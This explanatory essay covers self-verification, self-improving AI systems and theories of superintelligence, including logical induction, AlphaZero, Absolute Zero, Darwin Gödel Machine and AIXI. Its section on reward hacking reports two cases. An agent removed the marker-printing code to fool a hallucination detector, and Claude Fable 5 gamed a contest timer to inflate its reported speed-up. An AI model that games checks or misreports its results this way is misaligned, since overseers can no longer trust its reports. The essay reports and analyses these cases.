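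Suppose the present program outputs 0, and an improved program would output 1. Someone proposes a new program that contains a copy of the gate. The new program runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is therefore wrong either way, because it either accepts a program that isn't an improvement or rejects one that is.

Letting the gate make random choices doesn't solve the problem. If such a gate always finished and was wrong at most a third of the time on every input, a computer could try every possible sequence of coin flips and take the more probable answer, which would give a perfect gate. Moser and colleagues also proved that no program can reliably find an improvement in a list of proposals, even if it can read the code that generates the list.

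The result is close to a classical theorem about what computers can't decide, as the paper acknowledges. It is easy to read too much into it. A gate that rejects everything never lets a harmful change through, and a gate that accepts only proven improvements is safe if its axioms are true. Both will miss improvements, but that may be a reasonable tradeoff for safety.

A gate can also meet all the conditions if it judges programs by a limited test. Suppose it runs each proposal on a fixed list for an hour and picks one that scores higher than the current version. It always finishes, and it is never wrong about the first hour. But each new version could do slightly better in the first hour and slightly worse afterwards. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of versions in which every accepted change raises the test score and lowers the true score. This is a serious risk for systems that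 rewrite themselves based on tests instead of proofs.

### Trust without proof

People rarely have proof that their future judgement will be sound, but they can still have good reason to expect it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't describe this kind of expectation well, because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For example, arithmetic determines whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian would already be certain of the answer. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit should give a 7 a probability of about 10%.

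*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that can hold such beliefs. It treats the probability of each statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Simulated traders look for patterns in the prices, and the program sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on its losses can make unlimited profits. For example, if the program kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could keep selling those shares at a profit.

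Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a program, called a logical inductor, learns to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, for any statement φ and probability p:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

Suppose the program now gives a statement a probability of 10%. If it learned that it would later give the statement more than 95%, it would immediately raise its probability to at least about 95%. Its present probability is also close to the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Good's theorem needs this last condition to apply to thinking.

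This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the program never proves that its beliefs are right, and its trust has exceptions. An example is the sentence "At noon tomorrow, the program will give this sentence a probability below 80%." If the program were sure the sentence was true, it would give a probability above 80%, making the sentence false. If it were sure the sentence was false, it would give a probability below 80%, making the sentence true. Over a series of such sentences, the program learns to give probabilities so close to 80% that no efficient trader can predict whether they will be above or below it.

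The program handles consistency similarly. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program eventually assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that no proof of a contradiction is shorter than a million symbols, or than any other length that a computer can calculate. The probability it assigns to there being no such proof of any length settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody has a useful limit on how long that is. The program also uses far too much computation to be practical and doesn't make decisions. The theorem assumes that later beliefs come from the same program running correctly, so a real machine couldn't use it to check whether someone had altered its code.

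### Predicting oneself

An agent that plans ahead also has to predict what it and other agents will do. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The players can't both predict each other perfectly, because whichever was about to lose would switch.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoided the contradiction by allowing some answers to be random. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle. A program can query the oracle on whether some program M outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

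Suppose M queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, M would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because M would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 50%, and a random answer is allowed in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle gives acceptable answers to all such questions at once. Agents that use it to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

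However, no ordinary computer program can serve as a reflective oracle. A computer can produce a series of guesses that get closer to the oracle's answers, but it can't tell how close the latest guess is. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), which applied reflective oracles to agents that learn about one another over time, described its results as "purely theoretical", though it showed that computers could approximate them. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* and described an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

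### Newer work on trusting a successor

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to agents that might rewrite themselves. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if it wouldn't choose to change that self. The paper proves that an agent that picks its entire plan at the start, covering every situation it might meet, never strictly prefers a plan that involves rewriting itself. The proof assumes that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how its code works.

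A real agent can't plan for everything at the start, so Demski and colleagues also studied one that makes each decision separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red now, even though green both times would be better. If they assumed that such problems never arise, Demski and colleagues could prove that the agent wouldn't want to rewrite itself. But they called this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, and they went on to look for narrower assumptions.

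*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives another example of what an agent may have to give up to trust itself. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about itself. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this by dropping some principles that had seemed obvious.

### What a mind can still establish

Gödel's and Löb's theorems show that no consistent system of the kind they cover can prove its own consistency, or that everything it proves is true. Such a system can still prove a lot about particular programs, including that a sorting program always puts a list in order.

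A mind can also find its own errors. If a system is inconsistent, a computer that lists all of its proofs will eventually reach a contradiction. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege to point out a contradiction in the system of logic Frege had worked on for years. Mathematicians have used the standard axioms of set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the axioms are consistent, because many people have looked hard for a contradiction and could have found one if it existed.

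A mind can also test its reasoning against the world. An engineer can build a bridge and see whether it stands, and a forecaster can see whether it rains. The engineer still has to trust her eyes and her reasoning, but unlike Roxanne, she could get a result she didn't expect. Someone else can also repeat the test with different instruments, just as a second proof checker can catch mistakes in the first.

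Gödel's theorem doesn't show that human minds can do something machines can't. The argument that it does relies on our seeing that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic itself can't prove. But ZFC can prove it, and a computer can check the proof. A person who is sure of it without a proof is relying on intuition or experience, and neither guarantees that it's true. The theorems also apply to human reasoning only if it follows fixed rules, which nobody has established. The problem with Roxanne's gauge doesn't depend on whether it does, and people are no more able than machines to check their reasoning without using it.

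## What happens when a system sets, solves and marks its own tasks?

A chess player without a coach or an opponent can still improve by playing both sides of the board. Checkmate ends the game whether she expected it or not, so she can test her reasoning without having to prove it sound. An AI system can practise in a similar way. It chooses a task, attempts it, judges the attempt, learns from the result and chooses another task to suit its new level. If every step works, nobody has to supply questions or answers, so the system isn't limited to what people already know.

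### Why games are the easy case

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese game similar to chess, by playing against itself. It began with the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. AlphaZero uses these suggestions to search ahead and choose each move until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network to predict the result more accurately and to suggest the moves that came out best in the search. AlphaZero plays its next games with the improved network.

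Self-play sets tasks of suitable difficulty because the opponent is always as strong as the player. A beginner who only plays grandmasters loses every game and learns little from the results, but learns more from games against an equal, which either side could win. The rules determine who has won, and they are as reliable for superhuman players as for beginners. A human expert marking each move would eventually have become less skilled than the system, like the physicists whose answer keys GPT-6 Astra corrected.

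*Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaZero used one design to become stronger than the other leading programs in all three games. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero had evidently learned which moves were worth thinking about.

Few activities outside games have rules that settle every result. Computer programming and formal proof come closest, and much of the work on self-play for language models has used them.

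### A model that writes its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model both invent coding tasks and solve them. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. Each round then went as follows:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different program, along with an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system drops the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives two different outputs.
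3. The system hides one part of the task, and the model tries to work it out.
4. Python checks the attempts by running the code.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights for both jobs, proposing and solving.

Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one. The model might be given the program and the input 3, and have to predict the output, 7. It might instead be given the program and the output, and have to find an input that produces it. In the hardest version, it is given several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program, which Python then tests on pairs the model wasn't given.

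The solver earns a reward for being right. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the success rate is 0% or 100%

| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 |

With eight attempts per task, this expected reward is highest, at 0.65, for a task that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. A task with a 1% success rate would earn 0.99 if the system knew the rate exactly, but the system estimates it from a limited number of attempts, and a task that the solver fails every time earns nothing. A task that the solver gets right 5% of the time has about a two in three chance of producing no successes in eight attempts, so its expected reward is only 0.29.

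The main model had 7 billion weights and was already good at coding. Its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, although it was trained only on coding tasks it had generated. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected, scored 48.6.

Learning to propose better tasks contributed little of this improvement. In a version of the experiment with a less specialised model, the full method raised the average by 7.0 points, while training only the solver raised it by 5.6. Most of the benefit apparently came from practising on many tasks with reliable marking.

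"Zero data" also needs some qualification. The model had already read a great deal of human text and code, and people had designed Python, the three kinds of task and the rewards. A model from another family, Llama, gained only 3.2 points, less than from ordinary training on human problems. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) went further and began with two untrained networks. One wrote programs that produced strings of data, and the other learned to predict them. As they practised, the second network also got better at predicting natural data that neither had seen.

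### When the exercises stop being useful

A task can be difficult without teaching anything worth knowing. Bailey, Wen and colleagues found this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), when they ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies had. One copy of a model with 7 billion weights, the solver, tried to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean. For each statement it hadn't yet proved, a second copy, the conjecturer, wrote an easier related problem as a stepping stone.

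The conjecturer learned to write long, convoluted problems when its reward depended only on the solver's success rate. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original statements. The solver could prove many of these problems, but practising on them helped it less with the statements that mattered.

Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy, the guide, to score each problem for relevance and clarity. They multiplied this score by the difficulty reward, so a problem had to score well on both. With the guide, the problems stayed close to the originals in length and style. After 200 rounds, the model had proved more of the statements than a model almost a hundred times larger could prove with four attempts at each. The smaller model had an advantage, though, because it had made millions of attempts at these same statements.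 A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning, which left 1,346 of the statements unproved. The guided system eventually proved almost 10% of those.

Keeping the conjecturer fixed prevented it from getting worse, but the solver soon mastered all the problems the conjecturer tended to write. Training the solver could also stop the conjecturer from learning. Under one popular method, the solver became so predictable that it either always proved a given problem or always failed, and the conjecturer got no reward in either case.

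Another option is to filter the tasks. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested several rewards and found that a strict filter on which tasks entered training kept self-play stable with all of them, while none could prevent a collapse without it. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, giving the proposer access to correct answers made matters worse, because cleaner tasks helped the solver settle faster on consistent but wrong answers.

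*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for a task if training on it would change the solver's weights in much the same direction as training on a trusted set of examples. This method scored higher on average than Absolute Zero in both coding and mathematics. But in a version for Lean proofs, the proposer could see some of the trusted examples and learned to copy them, so the researchers also had to reward novelty.

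### A program that edits itself

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite its own code only after proving that the change is useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The agent studies records of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then tries ten programming tasks and goes on to more if it does well.

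Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive. The system can choose any version in the archive to modify next, but favours those with high scores and few descendants. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

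The new features were fairly ordinary. For example, the agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and keep the best. These features were still useful with a different language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the original agent and 59.5% with the evolved one.

The archive helped because progress wasn't steady. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. A system without an archive, which always built on its latest version, did worse because one bad change held back every later version. The gains also tapered off quickly when the original agent made all the changes.

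Some of the measured improvement was luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Luck also contributed to the measured improvement when the models in Epoch AI's InnovationEval kept the best of several training runs.

People still chose the tasks and the rules of the search, and the language model's weights never changed. A fixed procedure also determined what each agent worked on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the system rewrite this procedure too. The new system did about as well as its predecessor on Polyglot. It also learned to predict with 71% accuracy whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. The older system made almost no progress on either task until researchers adapted it by hand, after which the difference between the two systems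 was no longer statistically significant.

What the system learned about how to improve also carried over to new work. After practice on papers and robots, it was much better at developing programs to grade Olympiad mathematics, a task on which the original version had made little or no headway. The practised system had added a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance. Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't yet show that the improvement speeds itself up or continues without limit.

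### How a flawed judge teaches cheating

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what people intended. It makes a single test result misleading, but it can also spread when training repeatedly rewards it. Suppose a system earns a reward whenever its code passes the tests. At first, one attempt in 100 tampers with the tests, which always works, while only 10% of the honest attempts succeed. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to the reward it earned, the odds of cheating rise tenfold every round. Over three rounds, the share of attempts that cheat goes from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%.

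The arithmetic is the same as for the imperfect checker that multiplied the odds of a right answer, but here it multiplies the odds of a wrong one. Honest skill would also improve, slowing the shift towards cheating, but cheating would keep its advantage until honest attempts succeeded every time.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, so the researchers asked the system to fix this. The agent's code printed special markers whenever it ran a tool, and the researchers' detector checked whether the model had written those markers itself, which meant it had made up the tool use. One version of the agent actually made up fewer tool uses and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after two modifications, by removing the code that printed the markers. The researchers had told the agent not to change the markers, and had hidden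 the detector's code because agents cheated more often when they could see it.

Claude Fable 5 did something similar in a contest researchers ran in July 2026. The aim was to train a network to recognise small photographs with 94% accuracy, as fast as possible on one chip. The record was 1.98 seconds. Fable found a real improvement by starting with shrunken images and moving to full-size ones later. The idea was common in other contests, but no published solution to this one had used it. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, couldn't beat the record.

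Fable also found ways to influence the timer. It moved some data preparation to before the clock started, submitted the same code repeatedly to try to get a faster machine, and added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool down. The contest's timer showed a 22% improvement. When the researchers removed the tricks and ran the best solution 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%.

In its notes, Fable called the real speed-ups "genuine" but didn't use the word for the faster machines or the cooling pause, so it could apparently tell the difference. It often turned to the tricks after declaring the work finished, when an automatic message told it to keep improving its score. Fable's weights didn't change during the contest, but a loop that trained it on the timer's results would have rewarded the tricks along with the better method. People had to inspect the code to separate them.

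### Does superhuman AI need to be open-ended?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that a superhuman system must be able to keep making discoveries. They call a system open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable to an observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items:

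novel: however far ahead T is, some later item T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

learnable: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

A good mathematics course stays both novel and learnable for as long as it lasts. A student who has finished chapter 5 finds chapter 20 harder to predict than chapter 10, but would find chapter 20 less surprising after reading up to chapter 10. A television showing random pictures isn't novel in this sense, because later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help to predict later ones.

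By this definition AlphaGo was open-ended, though only in Go. It kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who could then learn from them. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn everything in it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a superhuman system will have to produce its own evidence by forming hypotheses and testing them.

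This is convincing for a system that has to go beyond existing knowledge, but less so for one that only has to outperform people at the tasks they do now. The second kind of system could stay superhuman for a long time even if it eventually stopped making discoveries. The definition also depends on the observer. If a superintelligence's work became too advanced for people to learn from, it would no longer count as open-ended to them, however much it was discovering. Hughes and colleagues accept this and treat it as a reason to build systems that people can follow. Novel work also isn't necessarily useful, since a system could produce obscure theorems forever.

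In most self-improving systems, people decide what the system practises, how it learns and what counts as progress. In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) call this extrinsic metacognition and argue that lasting improvement needs the intrinsic kind, in which the system makes these decisions itself. Such a system would have to know its own strengths and weaknesses, plan what to learn and how, and then judge whether the plan had worked.

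They give two reasons why a fixed loop should eventually stall. First, the loop may not suit a new field. For example, a method for learning to reason from worked answers wouldn't suit learning to control a robot's hand. Second, the system can outgrow the loop, just as an athlete new to a sport improves quickly by correcting simple mistakes but later needs a different kind of training.

One of Liu and van der Schaar's examples is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It chose its own goals and did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum, although its method of learning stayed the same. They describe such evidence as preliminary. *Hyperagents* is a stronger test because the system could change how it improved, and versions that couldn't made much less progress. But a procedure that people had tailored to the tasks came close to matching it, so the main advantage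 may be that no person has to adapt the procedure each time.

Liu and van der Schaar suggest that people and agents share control, because a system that sets all of its own goals could get stuck in unproductive practice or drift away from what people want.

### Do the gains level off?

Systems that set, solve and mark their own tasks have so far usually stopped improving, or nearly stopped, after a few rounds. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a small model improved for three rounds of self-play and then gained little in the next three. *Tool-R0* (2026), which used self-play to teach models to use software tools, found that weaker models often stopped improving after a few rounds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes collapse as the default outcome when the filter on tasks fails or the reward no longer matches reality.

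Bailey and colleagues estimated from their curves that the system would eventually prove 67.1% of the statements with the guide and 65.5% without it. These estimates shift by about a percentage point depending on which data the researchers include, so the gap is small, though the guided system was ahead throughout the run. Both versions did clearly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but neither was on course to prove every statement.

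These systems levelled off for different reasons. The model that stopped after three rounds was learning to imitate a fixed set of answers, so it had little left to gain once it matched them. AdA, a DeepMind agent that practised in a simulated 3D world, had 25 billion task variants to choose from, yet it began to gain fewer new abilities after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

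Forgetting can cause a plateau even if the tasks and the marking are perfect. Suppose a system learns ten new skills in each round and loses 5% of the skills it has. Once it has 200 skills, it loses ten per round, so the total stops growing. Halving the rate of forgetting would double the limit to 400.

Most of these experiments trained small models, so they are weak evidence about where a leading model would stop improving. With Absolute Zero, the gain grew from 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights to 13.2 for one with 14 billion, and only the smallest model seemed to level off on tasks like those it had practised. Cowsik and colleagues also found that their system's predictions of natural data improved predictably as they added computing power.

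In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, explains why progress could remain gradual even with much stronger models. Each new model catches up with people in some areas, but poor judgement and weak self-checking still hold the work back. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive. Schulman thinks this cycle might repeat more often than people expect, but says the number of times is hard to predict.

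## Does a superintelligence differ from a brilliant human in kind or in degree?

People already have all three abilities. A violinist finds better ways to practise, a detective decides whom to question next, and an accountant adds up a column twice. Having these abilities would therefore not be enough to distinguish a superintelligence from a person. It might differ only in degree, in which case a person with enough time could do whatever it did. Or it might differ in kind, and do things that no person could do in any amount of time.

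### One scale for every mind

The best-developed theory of machine intelligence puts every agent on a single scale. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Their score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing an action from everything it has seen and done so far. An environment, μ, is a program that returns an observation and a reward after each action. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

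Legg and Hutter use simple agents to show how the scale works. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can only play chess. A more general learner keeps a table of which action has been rewarded best after each observation, and tries a random action one time in ten. This learner would lose to Deep Blue at chess but score higher overall.

Suppose a game rewards an agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time. The table learner can't learn this rule because its table doesn't record its previous action, but a version that remembers the last two steps can. Another game gives a small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide, nothing for climbing it, and a large reward for sliding down. Climbing and then sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting twice, but an agent has to look two steps ahead to see this.

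Each improvement raises the score, and no point on the scale separates one kind of mind from another, so Genewein and colleagues treat AGI and superintelligence as regions of a continuum. But two minds with similar total scores can still differ in kind on a particular task. For example, the table learner could play the alternating game for a thousand years without learning to alternate, while its successor would learn quickly.

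Nobody can measure where a person stands on this scale. No program can compute K(μ) for every environment, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the score as unsuitable for directly evaluating real agents. Legg and Hutter thought people might not score especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that nearly all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. A superintelligence would probably outperform brilliant people mainly in complicated environments, which barely affect the score.

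### The agent at the top

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. It considers every computable world, gives each one a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem:

w(ν given h) = w(ν) × P(h in ν) / Σ w(ν′) × P(h in ν′)

It then follows the plan π with the highest average value:

Σ w(ν given h) × V(π, ν given h)

Here ν is one possible world and h is the history so far. The prior weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), and P(h in ν) is the probability that this world would have responded to the agent's actions as the agent observed. V is the expected future reward from following the plan in that world. Before any evidence arrives, the second formula is the Legg–Hutter score, so no agent can score higher than AIXI.

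AIXI can learn to learn without a separate mechanism because it treats a series of tasks as one long history. Any feature the tasks share shifts weight towards worlds with that feature. In Harlow's experiment with monkeys, AIXI would come to favour worlds in which the food stays under the same object, and would then need only one trial with each new pair of objects.

Useful exploration also follows from the planning. AIXI would try treatment B on the first of the doctor's 100 patients, even without an extra reward for curiosity, because the trial raises the expected total. Genewein and colleagues point out that it explores only where it expects the knowledge to be useful, so it would soon stop watching a television that showed random pictures.

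AIXI is best on average, but not in every world. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no. Any sensible player soon learns to say yes every time, but in this world the player is shot after the thirteenth yes. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive.

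### An ideal agent that never explores

How much AIXI explores depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever trying anything new.

Suppose an agent can pull a left or a right lever, and its prior gives 99% to a world that punishes disobedience. This world behaves normally as long as the agent pulls the left lever, but never gives another reward once it pulls the right one. The other 1% covers all the ordinary worlds. While the agent keeps pulling left, the punishing world and the ordinary ones predict the same results, so no evidence ever changes the 99%. If 1 is the highest possible value, then:

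value of pulling right ≤ 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The agent keeps pulling the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if the right lever would give a reward every time. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The agent is like someone who never leaves a sect because they believe leaving means damnation.

The coin predictor that expected only two-headed and two-tailed coins had a milder problem. Setting aside 1% of its prior for other coins fixed it, because the tosses kept coming whatever it predicted. The agent with the levers also gives every ordinary world some probability, but it controls which evidence it sees, and it never collects the evidence that would correct it.

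With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI will imitate almost any fixed behaviour that keeps earning some reward. For example, it could keep predicting only a third of the digits in a binary sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half right. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the warning to other Bayesian agents in worlds where some mistakes are permanent.

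The score has the same weakness, because K(μ) depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language changes K(μ) by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for prediction in the long run but can matter a great deal for an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter proved that some languages would put an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the top of the scale. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

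They regard these priors as unnatural, but an earlier attempt to define a natural one failed. Forcing the agent to explore more only partly solves the problem, because the agent would then take actions it already expects to be very harmful or dangerous. The theory therefore supports a continuum for each choice of prior, but no single order holds for all of them. A superintelligence would have to be far ahead of humans in worlds like ours.

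### An agent that leaves itself out

AIXI can check its predictions against what happens next, but it can't examine itself. Every world it considers is one that a computer could simulate, and no computer can run AIXI exactly, so none of those worlds contains AIXI. It can learn that some action ends its rewards, but it can't consider that damage to its own hardware might change how it makes decisions, because it treats its decisions as coming from outside the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state such failures precisely and prove that they occur, concentrating on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

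*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead gives agents beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and everything around it. Such an agent starts out uncertain about itself and learns about itself from its own behaviour, as it learns about anything else. If the true universe is among the possibilities it considers, its predictions converge on the truth, even when other agents are learning about it at the same time. To guarantee this for a very wide range of universes, Meulemans and colleagues used reflective oracles, which no ordinary computer can provide.

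An agent that includes itself in its model of the world can make different choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that treats its choice as independent of everything else will betray an exact copy of itself, and the copy will betray it too. An embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and cooperate. Digital minds could meet exact copies of themselves every day, which people never do.

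Predicting oneself is still different from checking oneself. An agent that always made the same mistake could predict the mistake perfectly.

### What universality promises

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that any other mind can. A computer is universal if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes him as saying that brains already have this property. If another mind's advantage were only speed and memory, people could make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.

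Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, made a similar argument in December 2025, replying to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, LeCun had argued on a podcast that human intelligence is specialised, citing people's poor chess as an example. Hassabis answered that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines (idealised universal computers), which in theory could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". The two were partly talking about different things, since Hassabis described what a general design could learn without practical limits and LeCun described what people manage with the brains they have.

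Universality guarantees that a person could eventually carry out a language model's computation, but in practice it would take far too long. A model with a trillion active weights does roughly two trillion additions and multiplications for each short piece of text it produces. A person doing the same arithmetic with pencil and paper, at one step per second, would need about 63,000 years to finish the first piece, which is longer than civilisation has existed.

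The person also might not understand the result. A reader commenting on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that someone could build and verify a vast simulation without understanding what it did. A washing machine's chip would also be a universal computer if it had enough memory. It could run a superintelligence's program very slowly, but somebody would first have to write the program. Deutsch therefore needs the stronger claim that people can create any explanation as well as follow it. The theory of computation doesn't prove that claim, though it may be true.

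In an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Deutsch whether everyone can explain what the cleverest people can. In one survey, more than a fifth of American adults had trouble with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel suggested that if some of them could never have invented quantum computing, then not all people are universal explainers.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, looked for universality in learning instead of computing, meaning a learner that could keep improving itself without limit. Hall took two opposing arguments seriously. The first is that every animal hits a ceiling, as had every learning program up to then. The second is that fast learning requires strong assumptions, which make a learner less general.

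Hall's best reply is that individual scientists have limited memories, get set in their ways and die, but the scientific community has repeatedly replaced its basic assumptions and shows no sign of an upper limit. Different people bring different biases, and sooner or later somebody's bias fits the problem. A machine as intelligent as a person could be copied to form a similar community, so Hall concluded that machines would differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

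However, this argument is about the scientific community, and Hall suspected that the average individual falls just short of universality. A much faster machine with average human intelligence might then do a lot of work without improving itself, while one as able as a research scientist might improve itself rapidly. If so, some people already differ from others in kind. A superintelligence could also differ in kind from every individual but only in degree from science as a whole.

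### What animals can't learn

The case for a difference in kind usually starts with animals. According to Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Bostrom illustrates quality superintelligence with animals that can't reach human abilities even when people train them intensively. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster still couldn't write a chess program, so speed can't replace whatever it lacks.

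Hall accepts that people crossed a mental threshold that chimpanzees didn't, and the disagreement is about whether there is another threshold above us. The comparison with chimpanzees can't settle this, because it shows only that such thresholds have existed. People have some ways to get past their built-in limits. For example, nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, but mathematicians represent such objects in symbols and get better at predicting their properties. On the other hand, a mind below a threshold might not be able to tell that the threshold was there, just as chimpanzees presumably don't notice that they lack algebra.

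Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach, described in *Superintelligence 5*, removes part of the disagreement. Direct reach is what a mind can do itself, while indirect reach includes what it can do by first building other minds. Speed, collective and quality superintelligences differ in direct reach. For example, one person working at ten times the speed will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten times as many people won't. Each form could eventually create the others, though, so their indirect reach is the same. If people can build a superintelligence, then in this indirect sense they can already do whatever it can, but they still might not be able to follow its reasoning.

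Genewein and colleagues mention a more practical test but decided not to use it as their definition. A system would pass if it did as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. People would still have to say which results they wanted. But if they could no longer improve the results, the difference between them and the system would matter in practice, even if a person could have caught up given a million years.

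### Knowledge and reasoning

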